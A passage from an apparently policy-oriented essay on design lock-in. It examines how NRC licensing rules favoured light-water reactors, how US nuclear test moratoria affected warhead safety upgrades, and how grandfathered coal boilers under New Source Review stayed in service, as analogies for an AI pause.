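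Later accidents support part of his original fear. One core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. Three melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 after a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The deadliest accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a different design that used water as coolant but graphite as moderator. When the water boiled away, the graphite kept slowing neutrons and the reaction accelerated.

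Large light-water reactors have run for well over 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), so the four melted cores amount to fewer than one per 2,500 reactor-years. A cleaner record for another design may be only weak evidence that it is safer. If that design's true accident rate were 1 per 2,500 reactor-years, and accidents were independent, it would have about a two-in-three chance of running for 1,000 reactor-years without a melted core. It is plausible that light water is less safe than heavy water or gas, but accident statistics can neither establish it nor rule it out.

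Utilities had a chance to reconsider in the 1980s, after Three Mile Island and years of cost overruns. According to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, executives in an industry survey wanted simpler, safer plants and were prepared to pay more for them, but they rejected any radical departure from proven technology. They asked for light-water reactors with passive safety systems, which cool the core by gravity or natural circulation and need fewer pumps.

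## Whether reactor licensing kept the old design in place

Critics of a pause can accept that regulators did not choose light water and still use the reactor analogy. They can make the stronger argument that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited an industry that built almost only light-water reactors, and that its rules then made every other design slower and more expensive to license, which made permanent a hasty choice that the market might have corrected.

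This argument holds only if the rules burdened the alternatives more than light-water reactors and someone would have been willing to buy an alternative under neutral rules. Showing that regulation made nuclear power expensive isn't enough, because rules that add the same cost to every design leave a country with fewer reactors but don't favour one kind over another.

### Rules written around water

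The first regulators, at the NRC's predecessor, the AEC, had almost no accidents to learn from, so they imagined the worst accident they considered credible and asked designers to prove that it would not harm the public. For a light-water reactor, this was a break in the largest coolant pipe. They also assumed that the plant lost outside power and that its most important pump or generator failed. The plant therefore needed emergency pumps to refill the core and a containment building strong enough to hold the escaping steam.

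These assumptions became detailed requirements. *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the NRC's regulations as "tailored to light water reactors". The NRC later began to consider how likely each accident was, but it added this to the old requirements instead of replacing them. Owners of existing plants mostly preferred this because they had already paid to meet the old rules and were wary of sweeping changes.

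The NRC has barely changed its main rule on the contents of a licence application since 1968, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, and the rule refers in detail to loss-of-coolant accidents and containment. Another rule requires applicants to analyse what would happen if a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, shot out of the core or dropped from it. The NRC developed its current siting criteria mainly for large light-water plants.

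These requirements fit a sodium-cooled reactor badly. Its coolant system runs at low pressure, so a broken pipe does not release a burst of steam. But sodium can catch fire, and a regulator whose experience is with water has to work out new requirements for that.

### What another design had to do

The rules did not forbid other designs. An applicant could ask for an exemption from each requirement that made no sense for its reactor and try to persuade the NRC that its own approach was safe enough. But the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in July 2026 that exemptions were "inefficient" and "not predictable".

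The NRC also requires applicants to show that their safety features work, through a combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. A light-water company could draw on thousands of reactor-years of operation, while companies with other designs had to run new tests or rely on records from a few old experiments. The NRC might then need to train its staff and write new computer models before it could check the results.

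Most of the cost came before the company had anything to sell. The National Academies put the NRC's fees at many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's tests, analyses and paperwork at many hundreds of millions. The NRC recovers more than 90 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates, so the first applicant with a new technology paid for much of what the NRC had to learn about it. Later applicants could benefit from that knowledge without paying for it, as in Cowan's bandit model.

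However, companies developing new light-water reactors also faced large costs. NuScale had spent $1.8 billion on a small pressurized-water reactor by 2023. Much of the cost of developing and licensing a reactor evidently comes from its being new, whatever its coolant. It is hard to say how much more a comparable sodium or molten-salt design would have cost.

The NRC could also freeze the details of a design. Since 1989, manufacturers have been able to have a complete design certified in advance, so that many plants can use a single review. The National Academies warn that this tends to fix the design too early, because problems often appear only during construction and each change may then need approval. Companies can avoid this by using the older two-step process, in which they get a construction permit based on a more general description, learn from building the first plant, and apply for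 an operating licence later.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear is Good for the World*, an essay from a think tank that favours nuclear power, adds a political explanation for the NRC's caution. Congress may summon a regulator to explain an accident at a plant it approved, but nobody will ask it why it blocked a plant that would have run safely. This does bias regulators against unfamiliar designs. Still, the public record contains few outright refusals, partly because there were so few applications. In 2022, the NRC ended its review of a very small reactor from the company Oklo, saying that Oklo had not adequately answered its questions, but Oklo could apply again. The decision could mean that the NRC was inflexible or that the application was weak.

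### More than forty years between approvals

On 4 March 2026, the NRC authorized a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the NRC (2026), this was its first approval of a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, and its first of a commercial non-light-water reactor in more than 40 years.

The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) goes further and calls it the first such permit the NRC has ever issued. Both descriptions can be right. The AEC, not the NRC, licensed earlier plants such as Fort St. Vrain, and the NRC may be counting the site work it allowed in the early 1980s for the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which Congress stopped funding in 1983.

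The forty-year gap in permits for sodium and gas reactors is weaker evidence of lock-in than it appears, because light-water reactors got no permits for most of that time either. The NRC approved no new power reactor of any kind between 1978 and 2012, even though the rules suited light-water designs. If biased rules had been the main obstacle, we would expect the NRC to have kept approving light-water reactors.

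The Natrium review was also fairly quick. TerraPower applied in March 2024, and the staff finished their technical review in less than 18 months. They used the old rules, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. So rules written for light-water reactors could accommodate a different design when a well-funded company applied. But TerraPower had unusual help, including a promise of up to $2 billion in federal money, so its success doesn't show that a small company could have done the same in 1995. Construction began in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026), but TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

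Research on alternatives also did not depend entirely on the NRC, because the Energy Department could run its own experimental reactors without an NRC licence. In 1986, engineers at its second experimental breeder reactor, in Idaho, switched off the coolant pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled, and the sodium-cooled reactor shut itself down without damage. The government closed the reactor in 1994 to save money and because of concerns about the spread of plutonium, so licensing did not cause this serious loss of testing capacity.

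### Who would have bought one?

American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and by only 2 or 3 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Utilities had to order plants about ten years ahead, and over ten years demand nearly doubles at 7 percent growth but rises by only 28 percent at 2.5 percent. Utilities that had planned for the faster rate had therefore ordered far too many plants.

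Steve Thomas reports in *The Next Nuclear Renaissance?* (2025) that utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders between 1974 and 1981, including every order placed after 1974. The collapse in orders therefore began before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Utilities with too much capacity had little reason to order any reactor, especially an unfamiliar one.

Costs were also rising, and regulation played a larger role in that. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* identifies two jumps in the cost of American reactors. The first followed a 1971 court ruling that required the AEC to examine environmental effects much more thoroughly. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors completed under the new requirements cost about 25 percent more and took over two years longer to build. The second followed the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors that were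 under construction at the time and completed later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed before the accident, even excluding interest.

The timing suggests that regulation contributed a good deal. But the comparison probably overstates its effect, because the plants still unfinished in 1979 included those already in trouble for other reasons. The essay also lists labour and material costs, a lack of standard designs, and a system that let utilities pass cost overruns on to their customers as causes.

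Even if regulation caused most of the increase in the cost of light-water reactors, that increase should have helped any rival design that could meet the same safety goals with simpler equipment. Regulation would have hurt such a design only if the NRC required the same equipment anyway, or if the cost of a first license application exceeded the savings.

The 2000s offer a better test, because by then several light-water designs had a smoother path through licensing. President George W. Bush's administration offered subsidies, and utilities proposed more than 30 reactors. Thomas writes that projects in states with competitive electricity markets soon proved too risky to finance. Elsewhere, utilities worried that state regulators would not let them charge customers for cost overruns. The NRC eventually licensed 14 reactors under its 1989 process. The American Action Forum (2026), a policy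 institute, notes that only two have reached commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they were finished six or seven years late at more than twice the forecast cost. Meanwhile, shale drilling made natural gas cheap, and a gas plant took only a few years to build.

Several light-water designs passed the NRC's review but found no American buyer. Combustion Engineering's System 80+ completed its review in 1997 and General Electric and Hitachi's large passive reactor did in 2014, but neither won any orders anywhere. NuScale's only American customer, a group of Utah utilities, abandoned its project in 2023 as costs rose. Easier licensing alone would probably not have been enough to sell an unfamiliar design, since even approved versions of the familiar one could not find buyers.

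### Light water under other regulators

France, South Korea, Russia and China all rely mainly on light-water reactors, even though the NRC has no authority there. Each country has its own regulator, and its state-owned companies could choose a reactor without persuading private investors. If the NRC had kept light water in place, other designs should have done better in these countries.

France bought a Westinghouse design and developed three series of reactors from it. South Korea imported nine reactors of three designs, including Canada's heavy-water Candu, and then standardized on a light-water model descended from System 80+, the design that no American utility had ordered. China bought reactors from France, Canada, Russia and the United States, and it too has built mostly light-water reactors. In May 2025 it had 57 reactors in operation and 28 under construction.

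These countries did not choose independently, though. France, South Korea and China started from American or French technology, and it was easier to use a design that another regulator had already examined. The American choice of the 1950s could have spread through exports, as the history of Euratom suggests. Russia is better evidence because the Soviet Union developed its own pressurized-water reactors alongside graphite-moderated ones. It started no new graphite reactors after Chernobyl, so in that case safety was a reason to move towards light water.

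Russia and China also kept building alternatives. Russia operates two large sodium-cooled fast reactors, and China connected a helium-cooled plant to its grid in 2021. Neither country has moved most of its orders to these designs. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments have cooperated on advanced reactors since 2001, once expected some of these reactors to be commercially available by 2025 but now expects none before 2050.

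Thomas concludes that alternatives to light-water reactors are at most a long-term hope. That may be too pessimistic, and he is wrong that nobody has ever built a molten-salt reactor, since Oak Ridge ran one for four years. But the record in other countries makes it hard to blame the NRC for the continued use of light-water reactors. Market entrenchment and the alternatives' technical problems explain more of it.

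### Making the same design safer

American reactors have become much safer while keeping the same basic design, so the lock-in argument is wrong to assume that an old design's level of danger is fixed.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, so part of the core melted.

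The NRC paused the licensing of new reactors while it revised its requirements, and existing reactors largely kept running. It issued hundreds of new requirements that also applied to plants already in operation, covering control-room instruments, operator training, fire protection, backup cooling and emergency planning. The NRC can still order such changes when they are necessary for adequate protection or when the benefits justify the cost, which limits grandfathering.

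Engineers also got better at finding the weak points. Probabilistic risk assessment traces the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each chain is. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that the pipe breaks and both pumps fail is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year.

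Suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, a single fault such as a fire disables both pumps together. The chance of the accident becomes about eleven times higher, because the shared fault is much more likely than two separate failures. A second pump is then less useful than a fireproof wall between the cables. A fire of this kind broke out in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems.

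The same year, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, published the first full assessment of this kind. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Four years earlier, AEC staff had put the chance of serious core damage at 1 in 100 million. Rasmussen's team also found that small leaks and human errors, both later involved in the Three Mile Island accident, contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break the rules focused on.

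Later estimates moved in both directions. In 1982, researchers estimated the chance of severe core damage at between roughly 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, based on accidents and near misses from 432 reactor-years of American operation in 1969–79. The industry disputed their method. In plant owners' risk models, the average estimate fell several-fold from the early 1990s, partly because of repairs and better operation and partly because the models became less pessimistic. Westinghouse estimates the chance at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year for its AP1000, the newer light-water design used at Vogtle.

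Accidents are too rare to check the lower risk estimates. American light-water plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melted core. If the risk had never changed, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that the only such accident would fall within the first 430 or so reactor-years. The record is therefore evidence that the plants became safer, but not very strong evidence.

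Retrofits leave in place the high pressure and compact core that worried Cowan. The AP1000 has passive cooling that older plants lack, but the United States has built only two. Extending the life of an old plant is much cheaper than replacing it. To the extent that regulation made replacements expensive, it kept less safe reactors in service. But the best-documented safer replacement was another light-water reactor.

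Other designs might be safer still. The National Academies say their possible advantages include low-pressure coolants, fuels that tolerate more heat and less radioactive material in each reactor. The Academies also list possible problems, including leaks and fires in sodium reactors and corrosion and frozen pipes in molten-salt reactors. Some companies want to use the advantages to justify a lighter containment, fewer operators or a site nearer to towns, which would trade part of any safety gain for lower costs. The NRC avoided wording in its new licensing rule that would imply that new designs are safer, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

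### New rules and their risks

Regulators can remove a bias towards the incumbent design, but here it took decades. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), another law firm's account, traces the effort from a 1986 policy statement through a 2007 feasibility study. A 2019 law then required the NRC to write, by the end of 2027, rules suitable for any reactor technology.

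The result, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) acknowledges that the existing requirements were developed mainly for light-water reactors. Under Part 53, the NRC sets the level of safety a plant must reach, and the applicant uses risk analysis to show how its design meets it. Part 53 is optional, so companies can still apply under the old rules.

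Two other measures aim to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut hourly fees for advanced-reactor applicants and required the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. The expected dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), as of 1 September.

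| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53 | In force since April 2026 |
| Use of test results from Energy Department and military reactors | NRC finalized the rule in October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the NRC's independent safety committee | NRC announced the rule in November 2026 |
| Separate rules for very small reactors | Proposed in May 2026, final version expected in January 2027 |
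| Rewrite of the main licensing rules, including light-water wording | Proposed in July 2026, final version expected in February 2027 |
| New radiation protection rules | Proposed in July 2026, final version expected in February 2027 |

Some of these changes directly address the bias towards light-water reactors. Removing irrelevant requirements helps other designs without lowering the standard they must meet. The rule on test results gives companies a way to gather evidence before they apply for a commercial licence, though they must still identify any difference between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety.

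Other changes reduce scrutiny of every design. The radiation proposal would drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", though the legal dose limits would remain. The independent committee will concentrate on novel technologies and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This focus should still cover a first sodium or molten-salt plant, but it leaves more to the judgment of staff working to a deadline.

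In *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf warn that governments are using AI's demand for electricity to justify weaker nuclear safeguards. They object to faster approvals and looser radiation standards while companies are proposing designs with little or no operating history. The NRC replies that it is removing unnecessary conservatism and will still require reasonable assurance of safety, but it will take years of operation to show who is right.

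Supporters of new designs also have reason to worry about haste, because a serious accident at the first Natrium plant could end interest in sodium-cooled reactors, much as Hallam's failure ended work on its design. Utilities would then go back to ordering light-water reactors.

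## Nuclear warheads during halts to testing

The United States has halted nuclear weapons tests twice, from 1958 to 1961 and since 1992. Thousands of warheads stayed in service during both halts. Designers used explosive tests to prove that a new or altered warhead worked, so losing the ability to test could lock in a less safe design. If a deployed warhead turned out to have a safety fault during a halt, the armed forces might have to keep it because nobody could prove that a replacement worked.

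### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, President Dwight Eisenhower announced on 22 August 1958 that testing would stop on 31 October. The Soviet Union joined the halt after two more tests in November.

A warhead contains ordinary explosive as well as nuclear material. A fire or a plane crash can set off the ordinary explosive, and designers try to ensure that this doesn't start a nuclear explosion. Early bombs relied on mechanical safeguards, which were hard to fit into the smaller warheads of the late 1950s. The last American tests before the halt dealt almost entirely with this problem and only partly solved it.

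The halt gave designers at the Los Alamos laboratory time to review the puzzling results. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history published by the laboratory, two members of the design group reported in June 1959 that several warheads in service, or about to enter it, might not be safe in an accident. The military stopped production of some weapons and imposed strict handling rules. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) states that the B28 bomb, one of the suspect weapons, was in effect grounded and that the Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold.

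Calculations could not settle the matter, so in August 1959 Los Alamos proposed a series of very small experiments that would release almost no nuclear energy. Nobody had decided at the start of the moratorium whether such experiments counted as tests. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff be confident that the work was honest and that the president understood it. Eisenhower approved the experiments after being assured that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of ordinary explosive, and officials in Washington told Bradbury that they were "not a nuclear weapon test". The first took place on 12 January 1960, and by April the laboratory had answered its most urgent questions. It carried out 35 in all, and Livermore, the other American design laboratory, did fewer.

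Fixing the faults was harder than finding them. For one deployed weapon, Los Alamos had already fully tested a safer version before the halt, so the military could modify its stock. Thorn and Westervelt say this was possible "only by chance". For another weapon, which was about to enter production, the experiments suggested a safe design, but nobody could confirm that it would work. The weapon had to wait until testing resumed, and getting the design right then took a long series of tests.

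The first repair may have mattered a great deal in 1966, when an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain and ordinary explosive in its bombs went off. The accident scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant one would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the repair.

### The W47 and its safety device

The W47 was the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Livermore had not made it safe by design before the moratorium, which ruled out the tests needed to do so. The laboratory instead added a mechanical safety device, a method that had worked in other weapons. Years later, inspectors found that corrosion was stopping the device from releasing fully when the warhead was armed. According to Miller and colleagues, a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads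 aged. Livermore replaced the faulty part of the warhead with a safer design and confirmed the change with a nuclear test.

The W47, the warhead on the Polaris missile, is the best example of a testing halt leading to a worse design, but it became less reliable rather than more likely to explode by accident. The loss of reliability was a serious military failure, since Polaris was a main part of the American deterrent, but a warhead that fails to fire does not endanger the people who handle it. Livermore could correct the fault once testing was legal again, so it did not last long after the halt.

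The W52, a warhead for an army missile, had a similar problem. After explosive accidents killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959, the laboratory switched the warhead to a less sensitive conventional explosive, relying on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. When it tested the new version, the explosion was only a fraction of the expected size. The moratorium was only partly to blame, because testing had resumed months before the W52 entered service in April 1962, and the designers had been too confident to test it sooner. They corrected the problem within three months of the failed test.

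The moratorium also didn't freeze the American stockpile. Miller and colleagues count 18 designs in service in 1958. The military withdrew one during the halt and introduced seven. Of the 24 in service in 1961, four had problems that only further tests could resolve. The government had restricted testing but not deployment, which created a different danger from lock-in, because the military kept introducing new weapons while designers had less chance to find their faults.

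Miller and colleagues at Livermore, who were arguing against a test ban, reported that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Members of Congress asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, for an independent view. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder reviewed the problem designs that opponents of a ban most often cited and concluded that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified. He also concluded that newly built copies of its warheads could be trusted without explosive tests.

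### Safety features before the second halt

The United States could test its warheads between 1961 and 1992, though only underground from 1963. If the earlier testing halt had been the main obstacle to safer designs, the designs should have spread quickly in those three decades.

In 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories raised safety concerns before Congress, and newspapers reported them. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, was safe "when properly and safely deployed" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). A House committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to investigate.

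*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the Drell panel's report for the House Armed Services Committee, concentrated on three safety features. Modern electrical safeguards keep stray current from arming a warhead. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely than conventional explosive to go off in a fire or a crash. A fire-resistant shell keeps molten plutonium from escaping. At the start of 1990, 52 percent of American warheads had the modern electrical safeguards and only 25 percent had the insensitive explosive.

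A lack of tests did not cause the delay. The electrical safeguards dated from 1972, and an earlier government review had found it "distressing" that work on existing weapons began only in 1984. Miller and colleagues report that when the B61 bomb received modern safety and security features, only the new explosive required nuclear testing. Nearly half the stockpile lacked a safeguard that designers could add without a nuclear test, at least on the B61. Officials had raised concerns about one short-range missile since 1974, yet it stayed on bombers ready for take-off until June 1990.

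The Drell panel blamed the limited budget of the programme for improving existing warheads and the priority it gave to producing new ones. The military also left older weapons unmodified because it expected to replace them soon. In this case, the prospect of better designs discouraged repairs to the old ones.

Military preference mattered most for the W88. Insensitive explosive delivers about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so using it would have made the warhead heavier or less powerful. A fully loaded Trident II would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, lose perhaps a tenth of its range, or carry somewhat less powerful warheads. In 1983, officials chose conventional explosive, judging the safety benefit of the insensitive kind to be minor because submarines are isolated. According to Miller and colleagues, the Pentagon generally ranked preventing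 an accidental nuclear explosion first among warhead requirements, size and weight second, and preventing the spread of plutonium third.

The panel saw "no technical reasons" to delay putting electrical safeguards in every warhead, or to delay putting the other two features in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. It also recommended an urgent review of missile warheads that lacked the insensitive explosive.

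### Kidder's estimate

Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, argued that testing had to continue because of the safety concerns. Members of Congress asked Kidder how many tests the improvements would require.

Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, graded each warhead from A to D by its safety features and then estimated how many tests it would take to upgrade the types still in service in 1995. Adding insensitive explosive would take about six tests per type. The total depended mainly on how quickly the government retired its older weapons:

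| Retirement of older weapons | Types still without insensitive explosive | Tests to add it | Tests to add it and fire-resistant shells throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| As already scheduled | 13 | About 80 | About 100 |
| Accelerated | 3 | About 20 | About 40 |

Faster retirement would therefore remove three-quarters of the tests needed to add insensitive explosive. Kidder thought that using tests more sparingly and substituting existing warheads might halve these totals. His final estimate was 10 to 20 tests to add the explosive to the remaining missile warheads.

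Aircraft were involved in 84 percent of the accidents he listed, so he also proposed a peacetime ban on flying with warheads or keeping them on planes that were refuelling, starting their engines or standing near busy runways. The Navy had already adopted the Drell panel's suggestion to load each Trident missile into its submarine before attaching the warheads, so that an accident during loading could not set them off.

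In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons and took bombers off alert. In a December update, Kidder (1991) found that once the planned retirements were complete, only three warhead types would lack insensitive explosive: the W78 on the Minuteman III land-based missile, and the W76 and W88 on Trident missiles. Upgrading all three would take 11 to 13 tests, while upgrading only the Minuteman warhead would take three or four.

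### The decision to leave the warheads alone

The government decided against the upgrades before testing stopped. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello 1995), a paper for an anti-nuclear group, quotes the official testimony. In March 1992, Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that the Air Force and Navy had reviewed every nuclear-armed ballistic missile and found insufficient evidence to justify changing the warheads or rocket fuel. In May 1993, John Deutch, another senior defence official, said that putting insensitive explosive in the W88 would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. A few days later, the admiral in charge of the Navy's missile programme said there would be "no gain in safety".

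The second halt began in October 1992, when Bush signed a law suspending tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests by late 1996, mainly to add safety features. That was enough for the 11 to 13 tests in Kidder's full programme. But President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and the government never carried out any of the permitted tests.

A shortage of manufacturing capacity was another obstacle. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium parts, had closed abruptly in 1989 for breaking regulations. Scheber (2025) writes that Bush decided not to reopen it and ended W88 production at about a third of the planned number. Kidder doubted that a safer W76 could be built without the plant, even if tests remained legal. In this case, a restriction on the factory rather than on testing made a safer replacement harder to build.

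The moratorium therefore did not cause the original decision to keep the three warheads, but it probably helped to make that decision last. Mello argued that safety upgrades would now make the stockpile less reliable, because nobody could test the new designs. He reported that Drell, too, had come to oppose redesigning the nuclear parts, because it would harm reliability, arms control and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The halt made that harm greater. An official who wanted a safer W88 in 1995 had to argue for an untested warhead or for breaking the moratorium.

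### Safety work without explosive tests

After 1992, the United States replaced explosive tests with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulations, laboratory experiments and regular inspections to check ageing warheads. The Los Alamos Study Group's *International Treaties*, a critical account from 1997, put the annual cost of stewardship at $6 billion including waste management, compared with a Cold War average of $3.7 billion for the weapons programme. The group also feared that the laboratories would use the money to create new designs that nobody could test.

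In its 2020 handbook on nuclear weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense states that every type of weapon in the stockpile dates from the 1970s or 1980s and was intended to last 20 years. The government has kept these weapons in service by refurbishing them, and it began returning rebuilt W76s to the Navy in 2008. Supporters of a permanent test ban saw this kind of freeze as a benefit because it would prevent more advanced weapons. One told a U.S. Senate hearing in the late 1990s that the nuclear powers would be "effectively frozen" at their current level of weapons development.

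However, the freeze did not stop all safety improvements:

| Safety measure | Did it need explosive tests? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring older types | No | Removed most warheads without modern features |
| Safer handling | No | Bombers came off alert, and the Navy changed how it loaded Trident missiles |
| Modern electrical safeguards | Not on the B61 | Present in every type left after the planned retirements |
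| Insensitive explosive in existing missile warheads | Yes, by Kidder's estimate | Still missing from the W76, W78 and W88 |

The W78 shows a way around the last obstacle. The W87, a warhead from another land-based missile, already had all three safety features. In 2006, after retiring that missile, the Air Force began moving its W87s to some Minuteman IIIs without an explosive test. The government plans to replace the remaining W78s with a newly built version of the W87, also without an explosive test. It has also refurbished the Trident warheads but kept their conventional explosive.

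Ageing has mostly threatened the reliability of warheads rather than their safety. Kidder found that safety problems were generally present in the original design, even if nobody noticed them for years. Better calculations could therefore reveal them during a halt, as they did in 1959. In the late 1980s, more realistic computer models again showed that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than designers had believed.

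A ban on all warhead research would have been much more dangerous than a ban on explosive tests. If Eisenhower had forbidden the small experiments in 1960, the military would have had to keep suspect weapons under severe restrictions, withdraw them or accept the risk. But the exception for these experiments needed a clear limit, as would any exception for safety research during an AI halt. Under President Jimmy Carter, American officials negotiating a complete test ban argued at length over which small experiments to allow. They settled on a limit equivalent to 100 pounds of ordinary explosive, 100 times the ceiling in Eisenhower's programme.

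## Power plants, cars and aircraft approved under older rules

American warheads stayed in service during the testing halts partly because nobody could prove that a replacement worked. With civilian equipment, legislators often protect the old design on purpose by grandfathering it, or exempting it from new rules, so a replacement is legal but costs more. Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation because the strictness of the rules depends on when a machine entered service.

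Robert Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found rules that are stricter for new things than for existing ones throughout American law, from water pollution to building codes. There are good reasons for such rules. It is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules after somebody has invested. The rules are also politically attractive, because they protect existing firms from new competitors, and factories that haven't been built have no workers to object. In the 1960s, California motorists defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to cars they already owned, while future buyers of new cars had no such lobby.

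But these rules can also lead owners to keep old equipment longer. In Stavins's model, a machine costs more to maintain each year, and its owner keeps it until maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, the price of what they produce rises, so old machines earn more and owners keep them longer.

Suppose an old power plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, rising by $1 a year as it ages, while a new one costs $50 including construction. The owner replaces the old plant in year 10. If a pollution rule adds $10 per megawatt-hour to the cost of new plants only, the owner waits until year 20. Suppose also that the old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, an ordinary new plant emits 6, and a new plant that meets the rule emits 1.

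| Who must meet the rule | Old plant closes | Total pollution after 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Year 10 | 160 | 220 |
| New plants only | Year 20 | 200 | 210 |
| All plants | Year 10 | 20 | 30 |

Under the rule for new plants only, total pollution is higher than with no rule until year 28. The last row assumes that controls also add $10 to the old plant's costs and cut its pollution to 1 unit. The delay then disappears because the rule no longer gives the old plant an advantage.

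### New Source Review

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 limited sulphur dioxide from large boilers built after 1971. Amendments in 1977 added a stricter programme, New Source Review. Anyone who builds a major new source of pollution, or modifies an old one in a way that raises its emissions, must first get a permit and install the best available controls. For a coal plant, this effectively meant a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Existing plants were exempt until their owners modified them.

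The exemption could save the owner of an old coal plant millions of dollars. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Legislators expected the old plants to close soon anyway, because they thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. But over 40 percent of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

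Court documents from a case against Duke Energy show how far an owner might go to keep an exempt plant running. By the late 1980s, some of the company's exempt plants were so worn that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit, though inflation must account for some of the difference.

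Owners could do routine maintenance without losing the exemption, but the line between maintenance and modification was unclear, and in 1999 the government began suing companies it accused of crossing it. Even an improvement that let a plant burn less coal per unit of electricity could trigger a review, because a more efficient plant would probably run more often and so emit more in total. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found some evidence that the risk of enforcement made owners invest less in old plants. It found no discernible effect on operating costs, so this second kind of harm may have been small.

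There is better evidence that the exemption prolonged the lives of old plants. Stavins describes a study in which Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but they mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Arik Levinson looked for a similar effect on the age of printing and paint factories and found none.

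*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the boiler study, also accounts for state pollution rules, which applied to many exempt plants. It estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. That implies a yearly chance of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. At those rates, 72 percent of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 percent of the others. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, since owners with both kinds had reason to use the boilers without scrubbers first.

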